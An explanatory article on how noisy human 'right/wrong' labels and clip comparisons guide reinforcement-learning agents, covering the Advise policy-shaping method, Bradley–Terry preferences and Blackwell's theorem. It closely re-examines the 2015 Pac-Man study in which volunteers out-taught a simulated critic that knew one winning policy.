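# Can noisy human feedback teach a learning agent better than an optimal critic?

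## What an optimal critic is, and why losing to a noisy teacher is surprising

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues asked 26 volunteers to mark a Pac-Man player's moves as correct or bad, and trained a program on their marks. The program learned faster from the volunteers than from a simulated teacher built around a strategy that always won.

The program used reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or learner, learns how to act by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts towards whatever earns more. Rewards can be rare, or hard to write down for a task like tidying a table, so researchers often add a teacher who watches the agent and reacts. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues,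 2021) surveys five forms of such guidance. The two that matter here are verdicts on single actions and choices between two pieces of behaviour.

### A grid with two shortest routes

In a simple example, an agent moves on a three-by-three board with a wall on the middle square. It starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the goal in the top right. Its state is the square it stands on, and its actions are up, down, left and right. Every move subtracts 1 from its total reward, and reaching the goal adds 10. If the agent tries to move into the wall or off the board, it stays where it is and still loses 1.

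Two routes, up-up-right-right and right-right-up-up, each take four moves and earn 10 − 4 = 6. *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies* (Sahni, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) reports experiments on a larger grid of this kind. Pac-Man is the same sort of problem with many more states, because each state includes the positions of the ghosts and the remaining food.

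A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward. The small grid has two optimal policies that never choose at random. They differ only in the first square, where one goes up and the other goes right. A policy that tosses a coin to choose between up and right in that square, and matches the other two everywhere else, is also optimal.

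The Q-value of an action is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. Researchers usually discount later rewards a little, but this example leaves that out for simplicity. In the starting square, moving up or right has a Q-value of 6. Moving down or left has a Q-value of 5, because the agent bumps into the edge, loses a point and stays in the starting square.

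The agent does not have these numbers at the outset. In Q-learning, the method that Cederborg and colleagues used, it keeps an estimate for every action in every state and corrects the estimate after each move:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state − old Q)

Here α sets the size of the correction and γ is the discount. The first time the agent happens to reach the goal, only the estimate for the last move goes up. In later games, the increase spreads backwards from the goal one square at a time.

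Until that happens, the agent has to explore by trying actions whose results it does not yet know. A common method is Boltzmann exploration, in which the agent picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ). A higher τ, called the "temperature", makes the choice more random. At τ = 1.5, the setting in the Pac-Man study, an agent with perfect Q-values would still bump into the edge about a third of the time on its first move. Exploration reduces the agent's reward, and in Pac-Man it can make the agent lose the game. A teacher can make these losses smaller or larger.

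### Critiques, comparisons and the Bradley–Terry formula

A critique is a "right" or "wrong" label on a single action. A comparison is a judgment that one piece of behaviour, usually a short video clip, is better than another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents on comparisons of clips one to two seconds long.

People do not always pick the clip with more reward, least of all when the two are close. The standard description of this is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that is closely related to chess ratings. If clip A earned a total reward of a and clip B earned b, then

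P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

The formula depends only on the difference between a and b. Suppose that in clip A the agent walks straight to the goal and earns 6, while in clip B it bumps into the wall once and earns 5. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that the teacher prefers A. If the agent bumps into the wall twice in clip B, the chance rises to 88%. If the clips show the two shortest routes, the difference is zero and the teacher is equally likely to prefer either.

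Researchers mostly use the formula to infer rewards from preferences. They fit a function, the reward model, whose predicted rewards make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, and the agent then maximises those predictions. In the plain formula, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap in reward grows, but people still make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the 73% above to 71% and caps the chance of a correct answer at 95%.

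### Three critics that make no mistakes

Researchers usually call a simulated teacher that makes no errors an "oracle." The term means little unless we know what standard defines an error, and researchers have used at least three.

A *single-policy critic* has one optimal policy and approves an action only if that policy would take it. If its policy goes up from the starting square, it marks a first step to the right as wrong, even though that step begins an equally short route. The simulated teacher in the 2015 study was a single-policy critic.

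An *all-policy critic* approves every action that belongs to at least one optimal policy. In the starting square it accepts both up and right, and it rejects the two bumps. Building one requires working out all the optimal policies first, so Sahni and colleagues used only simple grids when they built theirs.

A *reward critic* compares clips of behaviour and prefers the one that earned more of the task's true reward. Christiano and colleagues used one as a benchmark for their human raters. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) defines it formally as adding up the (discounted) true reward along each clip and choosing the clip with the larger sum. The paper also gives a softer version that chooses with a probability, much as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Because the softer version sometimes picks the worse clip, the name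 "reward critic" is best kept for the strict one.

A reward critic can be free of error and still uninformative. Suppose it compares two one-move clips, one showing a step towards the goal and the other a bump into the wall. Both moves earned −1, so the critic rates the clips equal, though a person would see at once which agent was making progress. Christiano and colleagues found this problem in Atari games, where both clips in a pair fairly often scored zero and their critic rated them equal.

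### What "teaches better" can mean

On the Pac-Man boards of the 2015 study, Q-learning eventually reaches an optimal policy with any teacher or none. The final score therefore cannot distinguish a good teacher from a poor one. Cederborg and colleagues instead averaged the agent's score over the first 1,000 games, so their result is about how fast the agent learns.

A teacher might also raise the final score when the agent would otherwise settle on a mediocre policy, or when training stops before the agent has found a good one. Zhang and colleagues compare this teacher to a sports coach, who improves an athlete's play despite being unable to play as well as the athlete.

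Other tasks have no useful score, so the only test is how closely the agent does what the teacher wanted. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward function, and judged the result by watching it. An agent can even pass this kind of test while scoring badly. In the driving game Enduro, they trained a car to stay level with other cars, although the game rewards overtaking them.

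In an experiment, human feedback may do better on one of these measures without doing better on the others. In the small grid, for instance, a helpful teacher could halve the number of games the agent needs without increasing the 6 points it eventually earns.

### Random and systematic error

Cederborg and colleagues describe a teacher's reliability by its consistency, C, the probability that a critique is correct. A teacher with C = 1 is flawless, and one with C = 0.5 is useless. A teacher with C = 0 is always wrong, but is just as informative as a flawless one if the learner knows this.

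More labels average out random mistakes, which are independent of one another and lean in no particular direction. With C = 0.7, the majority of three labels on the same action is right 78% of the time, and the majority of eleven is right 92% of the time. More labels don't remove systematic errors, which lean the same way each time. People make both kinds. Cederborg and colleagues treat errors as independent in their algorithm, but concede in a footnote that someone who misjudges a move once may well do so again.

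Teachers who compare clips can also differ in which comparisons they get wrong. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a study of robot learning, one simulated teacher follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so it errs mainly on close calls, where a mistake matters little. Another flips the correct answer with a fixed probability of 10% or 15%, so it gets easy cases wrong as often as hard ones. Li and colleagues also consider errors that depend on what is in the clips, such as mixing up clips that look alike or missing a small detail that matters. Software designed to filter out random flips often works less well on these errors, although in one of their walking tasks, one such pattern was easier to detect than random noise.

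Whether a label is an error depends on the standard, which matters for the Pac-Man result. The single-policy critic is never wrong by its own standard, but by the standard of all optimal policies it mislabels the step to the right every time. A volunteer who sees that both routes are fine, but presses the wrong button three times in ten, is less reliable than the critic when the agent goes up. When the agent goes right, however, the volunteer's labels converge on the correct answer as they accumulate, while the critic's remain wrong.

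### Why noise alone cannot help

Cederborg and colleagues had predicted that people would be useful teachers, but worse than the oracle. A year later, Sahni and colleagues called the outcome surprising and listed the flaws in the human critiques: people judged moves they imagined the agent would make next, accidentally hit the wrong button and looked away from the screen.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect the critic to win. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) studied when one source of evidence is better than another for every purpose, meaning that a decision-maker can achieve any result with the first source that they could achieve with the second. He proved that this holds whenever one can produce the second source by adding randomness to the first. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* calls the second source a "garbling" of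 the first.

Suppose a person's labels were the critic's labels with 30% of them flipped at random. A learner with the critic's labels could randomly flip 30% of them itself. Any method that works on the person's labels would work equally well on these, because both sets have the same statistical properties. The learner could also leave the critic's labels unchanged. So a learner that makes the best use of its feedback can do at least as well with the critic as with the person, and usually better.

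Adding noise can turn a more accurate signal into a less accurate one, but it can't do the reverse. In one of the lecture's examples, one signal is right 80% of the time and another 60%. Flipping a random third of the first signal's reports produces the second, but no amount of random flipping raises the second signal's accuracy to 80%.

The argument also applies to noise other than random flips. If people skip comparisons at random, the learner can discard labels at random. It can also reproduce a bias if it is given the bias and can observe what triggers it, such as two clips looking alike. The argument fails when mistakes depend on something hidden from the learner. A Bradley–Terry teacher is less consistent when the gap in reward is small, so its inconsistency carries information about the size of the gap, while a strict reward critic reports only which clip has the higher reward. A learner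 with the strict critic's labels could not reproduce that inconsistency unless it already had the rewards.

If people do teach better, their labels must contain information that the critic's labels lack, or the learner must handle the critic's labels badly, or both. The extra information could be, for example, approval of a second winning route or a sense of which agent is making progress.

The second possibility is less odd than it sounds. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) shows how someone who reacts too weakly to evidence can do worse with more of it. Suppose a bet pays 20 if some claim is true and loses 30 if it is false, so it is worth taking only when the claim is more than 60% likely. The person starts at 50% and moves only half as far as the evidence warrants. A coarse report should leave them at either 0% or 75%. When they should be at 75%, they reach only 62.5%,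 which is still enough to take the bet, and their average gain is 5. A finer report divides the 75% case into two equally likely cases, 62.5% and 87.5%. When they should be at 62.5%, they should bet, but they reach only about 56% and decline, so their average gain drops to about 4.6. Someone who updated correctly would earn 5 on average from either report.

The Pac-Man learner could make this sort of mistake because it assumed a consistency of 0.7 in every condition, including with the simulated teacher. It also took "wrong" to mean that a move was bad, but from a single-policy critic it means only that the critic's policy would have made a different move. In the small grid, a learner that interpreted the labels this way and had one for every action could take only approved moves and reach the goal in four steps on its first attempt, which no human teacher could improve on.

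An experimenter can distinguish the two explanations by changing the information and the learner's use of it one at a time. The first test replaces the single-policy critic with an all-policy critic and keeps the learner the same. The second keeps the labels and changes what the learner takes them to mean.

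## Policy shaping: how "right" and "wrong" labels steer a learner

The Pac-Man learner interprets labels using a method from Advise, an algorithm that Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced in *Policy Shaping* (2013). Most earlier methods turned each label into a number, such as +1 or −1, and treated it as extra reward, which can lead an agent to repeat the same actions just to collect praise. Advise instead takes "right" to mean that the action was good. It uses the labels to decide which actions to try, without changing the agent's rewards or Q-values.

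### From labels to a probability

The agent keeps a separate count for every action in every state. If D is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is good is

P(good) = C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

where C is the teacher's consistency. The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Before any labels arrive, the action has a 50% chance of being good. A good action earns a "right" with probability C, and a bad one earns it with probability 1 − C, so each "right" multiplies the odds that the action is good by C/(1 − C). Each "wrong" divides the odds by the same amount. Opposite labels cancel, which is why only the difference matters: five "rights" and four "wrongs" count the same as a single "right".

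With C = 0.7, one "right" label (D = 1) gives a probability of 0.7. Two "right" labels (D = 2) give 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. One "wrong" label (D = −1) gives 0.3.

### Combining the labels with experience

The agent also has its own probability for each action. In the 2015 Pac-Man study, these probabilities came from Boltzmann exploration. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which stores a range of plausible values for each Q-value and calculates how likely each action is to be the best. Either way, Advise multiplies the agent's probability for each action by the probability from the labels, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

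An agent on the starting square of the small grid has learned nothing yet, so it gives each of the four moves a 25% chance. The teacher has labeled the move up "right" twice and the move down "wrong" once. The products are 0.21 for up, 0.075 for down, and 0.125 for each of the two unlabeled moves. After rescaling, the agent goes up 39% of the time, down 14%, and left and right 23% each.

In this formula, blame can change an action's weight by a much larger factor than praise can. An action without labels has a value of 0.5, and praise can raise that to 1 at most, so praise can at most double the action's weight. Blame can shrink the weight by any factor. At C = 0.7, five "wrong" labels cut it to about a thirty-fifth of what it was, so a teacher who keeps labeling a good move "wrong" can do a lot of harm.

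Experience can undo some of that harm. Cederborg and colleagues collected all their labels before training began, so the labels' influence stayed the same while the agent's Q-values improved. Suppose a bad move has one "right" label and a good move has one "wrong" label. The labels favour the bad move by 0.7 to 0.3. At the study's temperature of 1.5, the agent's Q-values cancel this once the good move's value is 1.5 × ln(7/3), or about 1.3 points, higher. Winning at Pac-Man earns 500 points and being caught loses 500, so a few bad labels about a ghost soon stop mattering. They matter for much longer when a mistake loses only a point or two. If two moves are equally good, experience gives the agent no difference in Q-values to offset the labels, which keep biasing it towards one of them.

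The labels lose influence only because the agent becomes more confident in its own estimates. If the teacher keeps labelling, D keeps growing too. As Griffith and colleagues point out, enough labels would identify the best action on their own unless C is 0.5, although the agent may well find it first.

### The assumption of one optimal action

Griffith and colleagues also derived a second version of the formula, for a teacher who has only one optimal action in mind in each state:

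weight of an action = C^(its own D) × (1 − C)^(the sum of D over the other actions)

Now a "right" for one action is also evidence against all the others. If up has one "right" at C = 0.7 and the agent has no preferences of its own, up gets a weight of 0.7 and the other three moves get 0.3 each. The agent goes up 44% of the time, compared with 32% under the first version. The agent learns more from each label with this version, as long as the version's assumption holds. Griffith and colleagues tested this version, while Cederborg and colleagues used the first.

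Pac-Man often has several optimal actions in a state. Griffith and colleagues changed the game to break these ties, keeping one optimal action and taking 10 points off the reward for each of the others. This penalty is small compared with the 500 points for winning. Taking 10 points off the first step to the right in the small grid would make that route earn −4 instead of 6, so a critic would be correct to reject it.

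The penalty made a single-policy critic and an all-policy critic identical, so the 2013 experiments could not test what happens when a teacher rejects a good alternative. The 2015 study had no such penalty in its scoring, and Cederborg and colleagues suggested that their simulated teacher did worse than the volunteers because it rejected good alternatives.

In the reviews of *Policy Shaping* published by NIPS, a machine-learning conference, one reviewer called the assumption "a bit too strong" and asked about a teacher who wavers between two optimal actions. The authors replied that both actions would still become more likely than the bad ones, though more slowly, and that they expected a person to choose one far more often. Their answer covers a teacher who praises both actions, but not one who praises the first and condemns the second.

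### Tests in Pac-Man and Frogger

The experiments used two small games. Pac-Man had a five-by-five board, two food pellets and one ghost. In Frogger, a frog crossed a four-by-four board with two cars and two water hazards. A person labelled the optimal action in every state, and a program used these labels to simulate the teacher. This let Griffith and colleagues vary both C and L, the likelihood that the teacher comments on an action.

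They compared Advise with three methods that first convert a label into a reward:

- *Action biasing* adds the converted labels to the Q-values when the agent chooses an action, but does not store them there.
- *Control sharing* sometimes lets the agent choose for itself and sometimes makes it take the action with the best feedback.
- *Reward shaping* adds the converted labels to the game's reward, so they become part of the Q-values.

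Each method played 300 games per run, and the results are averages over 500 runs. The scores below show how much more reward the agent collected than one with no teacher, as a share of the maximum possible. Zero means the teacher made no difference, and a negative score means the agent would have done better alone.

| Teacher | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
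| Ideal (L = 1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Often wrong (L = 1, C = 0.55) | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| Rarely comments (L = 0.1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
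| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The table above corrects an apparent mistake in the original, which puts L = 0.1 and C = 1 under "Reduced Consistency" and L = 1 and C = 0.55 under "Reduced Frequency". The paper's text pairs them the other way round and describes the column with −2.87 as the worst case of reduced consistency. The headings are probably right and the numbers in brackets swapped. A shorter 2013 version of the paper has the same mismatch.

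Advise had the highest score in six of the eight tests. Its loss in Frogger was well within the noise, but action biasing did clearly better with the moderate teacher in Pac-Man. Advise's main advantage was that poor labels did it little harm. With C = 0.55, nearly half the labels were wrong, and Advise performed about as well as an agent with no teacher, while the other methods did much worse in Pac-Man. *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, a 2018 study that also used simulated teachers, found that individual methods were more likely to fail when too few labels were correct, and that learning could diverge.

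The comparison somewhat favored Advise because it had the true value of C in every test. Griffith and colleagues tuned the other methods for the ideal teacher and kept those settings for worse teachers. When they later varied the size of the reward in action biasing, large rewards worked well at C = 0.8, but at C = 0.55 in Pac-Man the best reward was zero. Someone who knew how unreliable the teacher was could have turned action biasing down or off.

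That would still mean retuning it for each game. On a larger Frogger board with 33,360 states, Advise still helped without changes, while the other three methods had almost no effect. They reduce the influence of feedback on a fixed schedule, and in the larger game that influence faded before the agent had learned much.

### Are the counted labels just another reward?

Another NIPS reviewer argued that Advise turns labels into values after all, because it counts them. The authors answered that D is used only to help estimate how likely an action is to be right, and is not part of the agent's calculation of future reward.

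The reviewer had a point, as a little algebra shows. With Boltzmann exploration, the second version of Advise chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp(Q/τ) × (C/(1 − C))^D = exp((Q + τ × D × ln(C/(1 − C)))/τ)

So each extra "right" has the same effect as adding τ × ln(C/(1 − C)) points to the Q-value at the moment of choice. At a temperature of 1.5, that is about 0.3 points for C = 0.55, 1.3 for C = 0.7 and 2.1 for C = 0.8. This is a form of action biasing in which the teacher's reliability sets the size of the bonus. (The match is exact only for Boltzmann exploration, which the 2013 experiments did not use.)

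The distinction between the bonus and a reward still matters, because the agent never stores the bonus in its Q-values. A reward spreads backwards to earlier states and can change the agent's goal, while the bonus affects only the current choice. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, therefore classes Advise as guidance on the policy, not as added reward.

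### When the learner does not know C

In practice, nobody knows in advance exactly how reliable a person will be. Griffith and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong estimate with a teacher whose true C was 0.8. When the learner assumed 0.55, it learned about as slowly as it would have with no teacher. When it assumed 1, it learned faster than with the correct value. This may be because it trusted the labels more and so explored less, which helped in such small games. Griffith and colleagues warn that too high an estimate can also lead to a poor policy, especially when comments are rare.

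*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) tested a learner that assumed C = 0.8 when the true value was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. The learner did badly whenever this was an overestimate. A teacher with C = 0.2 is wrong four times out of five, so a learner that trusts it will mostly do the wrong thing.

The solution is to estimate C during training. The learner starts with its own estimate of which actions are good, uses it to estimate how reliable each teacher is, then uses those reliabilities to revise its estimate of the actions, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. A teacher who is usually wrong ends up with an estimated C below 0.5, so their labels count in reverse. This worked at all four levels of reliability, although a learner given the correct C did better.

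Erskine and colleagues also had the learner ask for labels on the actions it was least sure about. With four simulated teachers whose C ranged from 0.9 down to 0.3, the total score in Pac-Man was 661, compared with 632 when the questions were chosen at random and 547 with no teacher. In a taxi-driving game, choosing questions this way made almost no difference. They think this is because the taxi has many good routes, so the learner may be unsure which of several actions is best when all of them are fine, and a label then gives it little useful information.

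### Continuous states and neural networks

Advise needs the agent to return to the same state many times. A robot arm almost never returns to exactly the same position, so most of its counts would stay at zero. In *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces (Student Abstract)*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021) introduced Deep Policy Shaping, which replaces the counts with a neural network that can also apply a label to similar states.

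The network estimates y, the probability that an action is good. If each label is correct with probability C, the action should get a "right" label with probability y × C + (1 − y) × (1 − C), and training adjusts y to make the labels received as likely as possible. If C is 0.75, even an action that is certainly good should get a "wrong" label one time in four, so an occasional "wrong" does not change the estimate much. The network could still memorise mistaken labels, so its estimates were also gradually forced towards 0.5 during training to make the labels' influence fade.

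They tested the method on a simulated arm with two joints that had to reach a target. The simulated teacher approved any action whose Q-value was within 2.5% of the best, so it accepted near-ties that a single-policy critic would reject. The authors flipped some of its labels at random and told the learner how many. Averaged over 100 random choices of the method's settings, the agent's total score over training compared with that of an agent without a teacher as follows:

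- with no wrong labels, it was 16% higher;
- with 25% wrong, it was 4% higher, which could be chance;
- with 40% wrong, it was 2% lower, which could also be chance.

A competing method, DQN-TAMER, did 6% worse than an agent without a teacher when 40% of the labels were wrong, a statistically significant difference. A longer version of the paper, *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, also reports results for the best of ten settings. With that setting, Deep Policy Shaping did 15% better than the agent without a teacher when 25% of the labels were wrong, and 6% better when 40% were wrong. Only the 15% gain was statistically significant. But finding the best setting takes many training runs, and each run needs a person's time, so the averages are a better guide to what a user would get.

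### Filtering out the mistakes

Both Advise and Deep Policy Shaping can fall back on the task's own reward when the labels are bad. *CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) removed that reward and trained agents on labels alone. It started with Deep COACH, which makes an action more likely after a "right" and less likely after a "wrong". With unlimited labels, Deep COACH eventually learned to balance a pole on a moving cart even when 40% of the labels were wrong. With a limited number, it did worse and over time lost some of what it had learned.

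CANDERE-COACH adds a filter, a second network that first trains on a few labels known to be correct. It then predicts what each new label should be. The agent keeps the labels that agree best with the predictions and reverses some of those that disagree most. With 30% of the labels wrong, this worked on all three tasks: the pole, a maze with a locked door, and a moon landing. At 40% it still beat the alternatives, but it was unstable on the pole and did not reach the score for a successful landing.

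These results depended on the clean labels. The pole task needed about 35 of them when 30% of the other labels were wrong and 40 when 40% were wrong, although a version that kept training the filter needed slightly fewer. When the starting set also contained errors, the method still worked with 10% or 20% wrong labels but began to do worse at 30%. *CleanRM* (2026), which trains reward models on clicks and likes, also relies on a small clean set, because the error rate generally can't be determined from noisy feedback alone.

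The labels can even come from people who aren't deliberately giving any. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) used recordings from twelve people whose brains produce a recognisable signal when they notice a mistake. Software detected these signals, and the agent learned faster with feedback from nearly all twelve people, including those whose signals the software read with only moderate accuracy.

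Deep Policy Shaping and CANDERE-COACH tolerated these error rates when labels were flipped at random, and CANDERE-COACH also needs to know the rate in advance. CANDERE-COACH's teacher was a single-policy critic with random flips added to its labels. If that critic rejects a good alternative, the label is wrong even before any flips, and the filter learns to keep the error.

People's mistakes may also cluster in particular situations. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz designed a method called REPaIR to handle this, and give the example of a camera that can't detect objects beyond a certain distance. Feedback from such a system could be reliable for nearby objects and useless for distant ones, so a single value of C would be too low for nearby objects and too high for distant ones.

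## Twenty-six people against a simulated teacher in Pac-Man

Griffith and colleagues had tested Advise only with a simulated teacher before Cederborg and colleagues tested it with people. Cederborg's team predicted that the simulated teacher would do better, that people's silence after a move would usually mean something, and that new instructions could change what the silence meant.

### The same moves for every teacher

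A teacher who gives an agent feedback as it plays affects what it does next, so two teachers soon end up judging different games. One might get better results just because the agent reached more instructive positions. To rule this out, Cederborg and colleagues recorded their own games of Pac-Man in advance, including both wins and deaths, and combined them into five-minute videos, so every teacher, human or simulated, judged the same moves in the same positions.

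The 26 volunteers came from the campus community. Each played on a large board for five minutes, then judged a practice video that didn't count. They pressed "c" for a correct action and "b" for a bad one, and Pac-Man paused after each move to give them time. They then judged one video from each of two other boards, board 2 and board 3. Nobody had yet told them how giving no feedback would affect Pac-Man's learning.

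The experimenters then told the volunteers that the study was really about what Pac-Man should do when it got no feedback. They told 13 volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake. These volunteers were to press "b" whenever it could have done better, and "c" only when they were sure it had made the best move. They told the other 13 that Pac-Man would take silence as criticism. This group was to press "c" for any reasonable move, and "b" only for a serious mistake.

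To measure the effect of these instructions, Cederborg and colleagues had each volunteer judge the same moves a second time. People might behave differently if they recognised a video, so the videos were mirrored left to right, with Pac-Man starting on the left instead of the right. The game was otherwise identical. To keep the two groups alike, the researchers put each new volunteer in whichever group would best balance playing skill, the amount of feedback and how positive it was.

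### A critic that knew one way to win

To build the simulated teacher, Cederborg and colleagues used Q-learning to train an agent until it had a policy that always won. They then wrote a program that used this policy to judge the recorded moves, as a single-policy critic does. The program gave no label to a move that the agent had never tried in that position during training. A winning policy can avoid large parts of the game, so the training may not have covered them.

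"Always wins" is a slightly looser standard than "optimal". Each pellet earns 10 points and each step loses 1, so a policy that wins by a longer route scores a little less than the best one. Cederborg and colleagues write about different ways of winning, which may not all earn the maximum score. A volunteer who approves of a slower win is mistaken by the optimal standard, but the mistake loses only a few points in a game where winning earns 500.

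Each learner received labels from only one teacher, so the volunteers' mistakes could not cancel out across people as they would in a majority vote. Each learner played 1,000 games. Cederborg and colleagues repeated this 30 times for each volunteer's labels, 100 times with the simulated teacher, and 100 times with no teacher.

During training, the researchers measured how well the agent would play if it stopped exploring and always chose the action it currently rated highest. They averaged this over the 1,000 games, so the scores reflect how quickly the agent learned to play well. The scores exclude points the agent lost while exploring, so a teacher could not raise them merely by preventing some risky moves.

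### The scores

| Teacher | Learning runs | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 426 ± 2 | 354 ± 7 |
| Simulated teacher | 100 | 444 ± 2 | 372 ± 5 |
| People, open-ended instructions | 780 | 462 ± 1 | 413 ± 4 |
| People told that silence means approval | 390 | 447 ± 2 | 371 ± 5 |
| People told that silence means criticism | 390 | 459 ± 2 | 410 ± 6 |

The margins are the published 95% confidence intervals, rounded to whole points.

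The simulated teacher added 18 points on each board. People given open-ended instructions added 36 points on board 2, twice as many, and 59 on board 3, more than three times as many. On board 3, agents sometimes went for the centre pellet first because it gave an immediate reward, and the ghost then cornered them. Some runs didn't settle on a good policy until around game 750.

The margins of error for the human teachers are too narrow because they were calculated as if all 780 runs were independent. Each person's labels were used in 30 runs, and repeating runs with the same labels doesn't measure how much labels differ between people. If we count 26 teachers instead of 780 runs, the margins could be as wide as ±6 points on board 2 and ±22 on board 3. The volunteers' leads over the simulated teacher, 18 and 41 points, are still larger than these margins.

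Some volunteers may have taught worse than the program. Cederborg and colleagues give no scores for individuals, but scores on board 3 varied much more with human teachers than without a teacher. If luck in learning caused the same amount of variation in both cases, the rest came from differences between the volunteers, with a standard deviation of about 44 points. Roughly one in six would then have taught worse than the program.

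There was also only one simulated teacher. Its margins of ±2 and ±5 cover the variation among 100 learners that all used the same labels, but not the variation from which winning policy Q-learning found. A policy closer to the experimenters' own style of play would have approved more of their moves, and might have taught better. Cederborg and colleagues could have measured how much the choice of policy mattered by building twenty or thirty critics from different winning policies.

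### What silence meant

The volunteers gave no label about 30% of the time. The learner can ignore this silence or count it as "correct" or "bad". Using the labels from the open-ended sessions, Cederborg and colleagues found that the learner did best when it counted silence as "correct".

Even when volunteers had heard that the agent would take silence as criticism, it learned faster if it took silence as approval. Perhaps people naturally stay silent when things are going well, and a few sentences of instruction can't change the habit.

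Cederborg and colleagues also offer a less interesting explanation: counting silence as approval pushes the agent towards the moves in the videos, which were better than random ones. The experimenters won some of the games they recorded, while a player who moves at random almost always dies. An agent that knows nothing yet is therefore likely to do better with a move from the videos than with one it has never seen, whatever the teacher thought of it.

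To check this, Cederborg and colleagues made up two sets of labels, one with every recorded move marked correct and the other with every recorded move marked bad. Agents learned significantly faster from the first set. The researchers say they would need to repeat the experiment in tasks with different mixes of good and bad moves to find out what people mean by silence. They also suspect that the answer differs from person to person. One teacher may stay silent when a move is acceptable but not the best, and another when a move is poor but not disastrous.

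The instructions about silence seemed to matter. Volunteers told to press "c" only for the best move scored 447 and 371, almost exactly the same as the simulated teacher, so the human advantage nearly disappeared. Tiredness probably doesn't explain this, because the other group scored 459 and 410 at the same stage of the session. But with only 13 teachers in each group, the difference between the groups could be chance if most of the variation came from the teachers themselves.

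### Did people win because they approved more strategies?

Cederborg and colleagues found that the simulated teacher had marked a number of winning moves as bad. They think the volunteers did better because people can recognise several ways to win. But when only one move escaped the ghost, the simulated teacher always approved it, and it never approved a move into the ghost.

The small grid from the first section shows how rejecting winning moves could slow an agent down. A critic that rejects a good move does little harm if it also approves an equally good one. In this experiment, though, teachers could only comment on the moves in the videos. Suppose the video shows the agent stepping right first, while the critic's policy goes up. The critic marks the step right as bad, and it can't mark "up" as correct because the video doesn't show that move.

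An agent with no experience has a 50% chance of making a good first move, since two of the four moves are good. After one "bad" label on the step to the right, the chance falls to 44%. If the step appears in five games, the critic marks it bad each time and the chance falls to 34%. A volunteer who marks it as correct four times and hits the wrong button once raises the chance to 59%. In this square, the agent does best with the careless volunteer and worst with the critic that follows its own policy perfectly, with no teacher in between.

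This shows the explanation is possible, but Cederborg and colleagues didn't test it, and other differences between the teachers could have produced the same scores.

People may have done better simply because they praised more. Since the recorded moves were better than random, any praise would push the agent towards decent play, even if the teacher couldn't tell a good strategy from a bad one. Comparing the volunteers with labels that marked every move correct would test this, but Cederborg and colleagues published no scores for those labels. If the labels did nearly as well as the volunteers, most of the benefit came from copying the experimenters. The results for the two kinds of instructions fit both explanations. Volunteers who had to be strict lost their lead, which we would expect if approving several strategies helps, but also if praise of any kind helps.

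The teachers may also have given different amounts of feedback. The volunteers labelled about 70% of the moves. Cederborg and colleagues don't report how many the program labelled, but it gave no feedback on moves its agent had never tried. If it labelled a smaller share than the volunteers did, it would have been less useful even with perfect labels.

The comparison also depends on how reliable the learner assumed its teachers were. The learner used C = 0.7 for every teacher, so one "correct" label multiplied the odds that a move was good by 2.3. With C = 0.95, the same label would have multiplied them by 19. The agent would have learned faster from the program's good advice, such as how to escape the ghost, but would almost have ruled out the winning moves that the program rejected, so the program's score could have risen or fallen. Nobody measured how often the program was right when judged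 against all winning policies, so there was no obviously correct value of C.

The cleanest test would replace the simulated teacher with an all-policy critic that labels the same moves. Sahni and colleagues ran a similar test a year later on simpler boards.

### Ten volunteers and a live agent

People beat a simulated teacher in Pac-Man again in 2018. In *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues had ten volunteers teach an agent while it played on the same small board that Griffith and colleagues used. Each volunteer taught the agent from scratch five times.

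One training run lasted 30,000 games and took at least an hour, so nobody could comment on every move. The researchers set a target of commenting on 1% of moves, and a display showed people how much they had commented. Most of the advice came early, which worked far better than spreading it out or saving it for later. The simulated teacher, also built with Q-learning, gave its advice during the first 300 games. The agent earned more with human teachers than with the simulated teacher.

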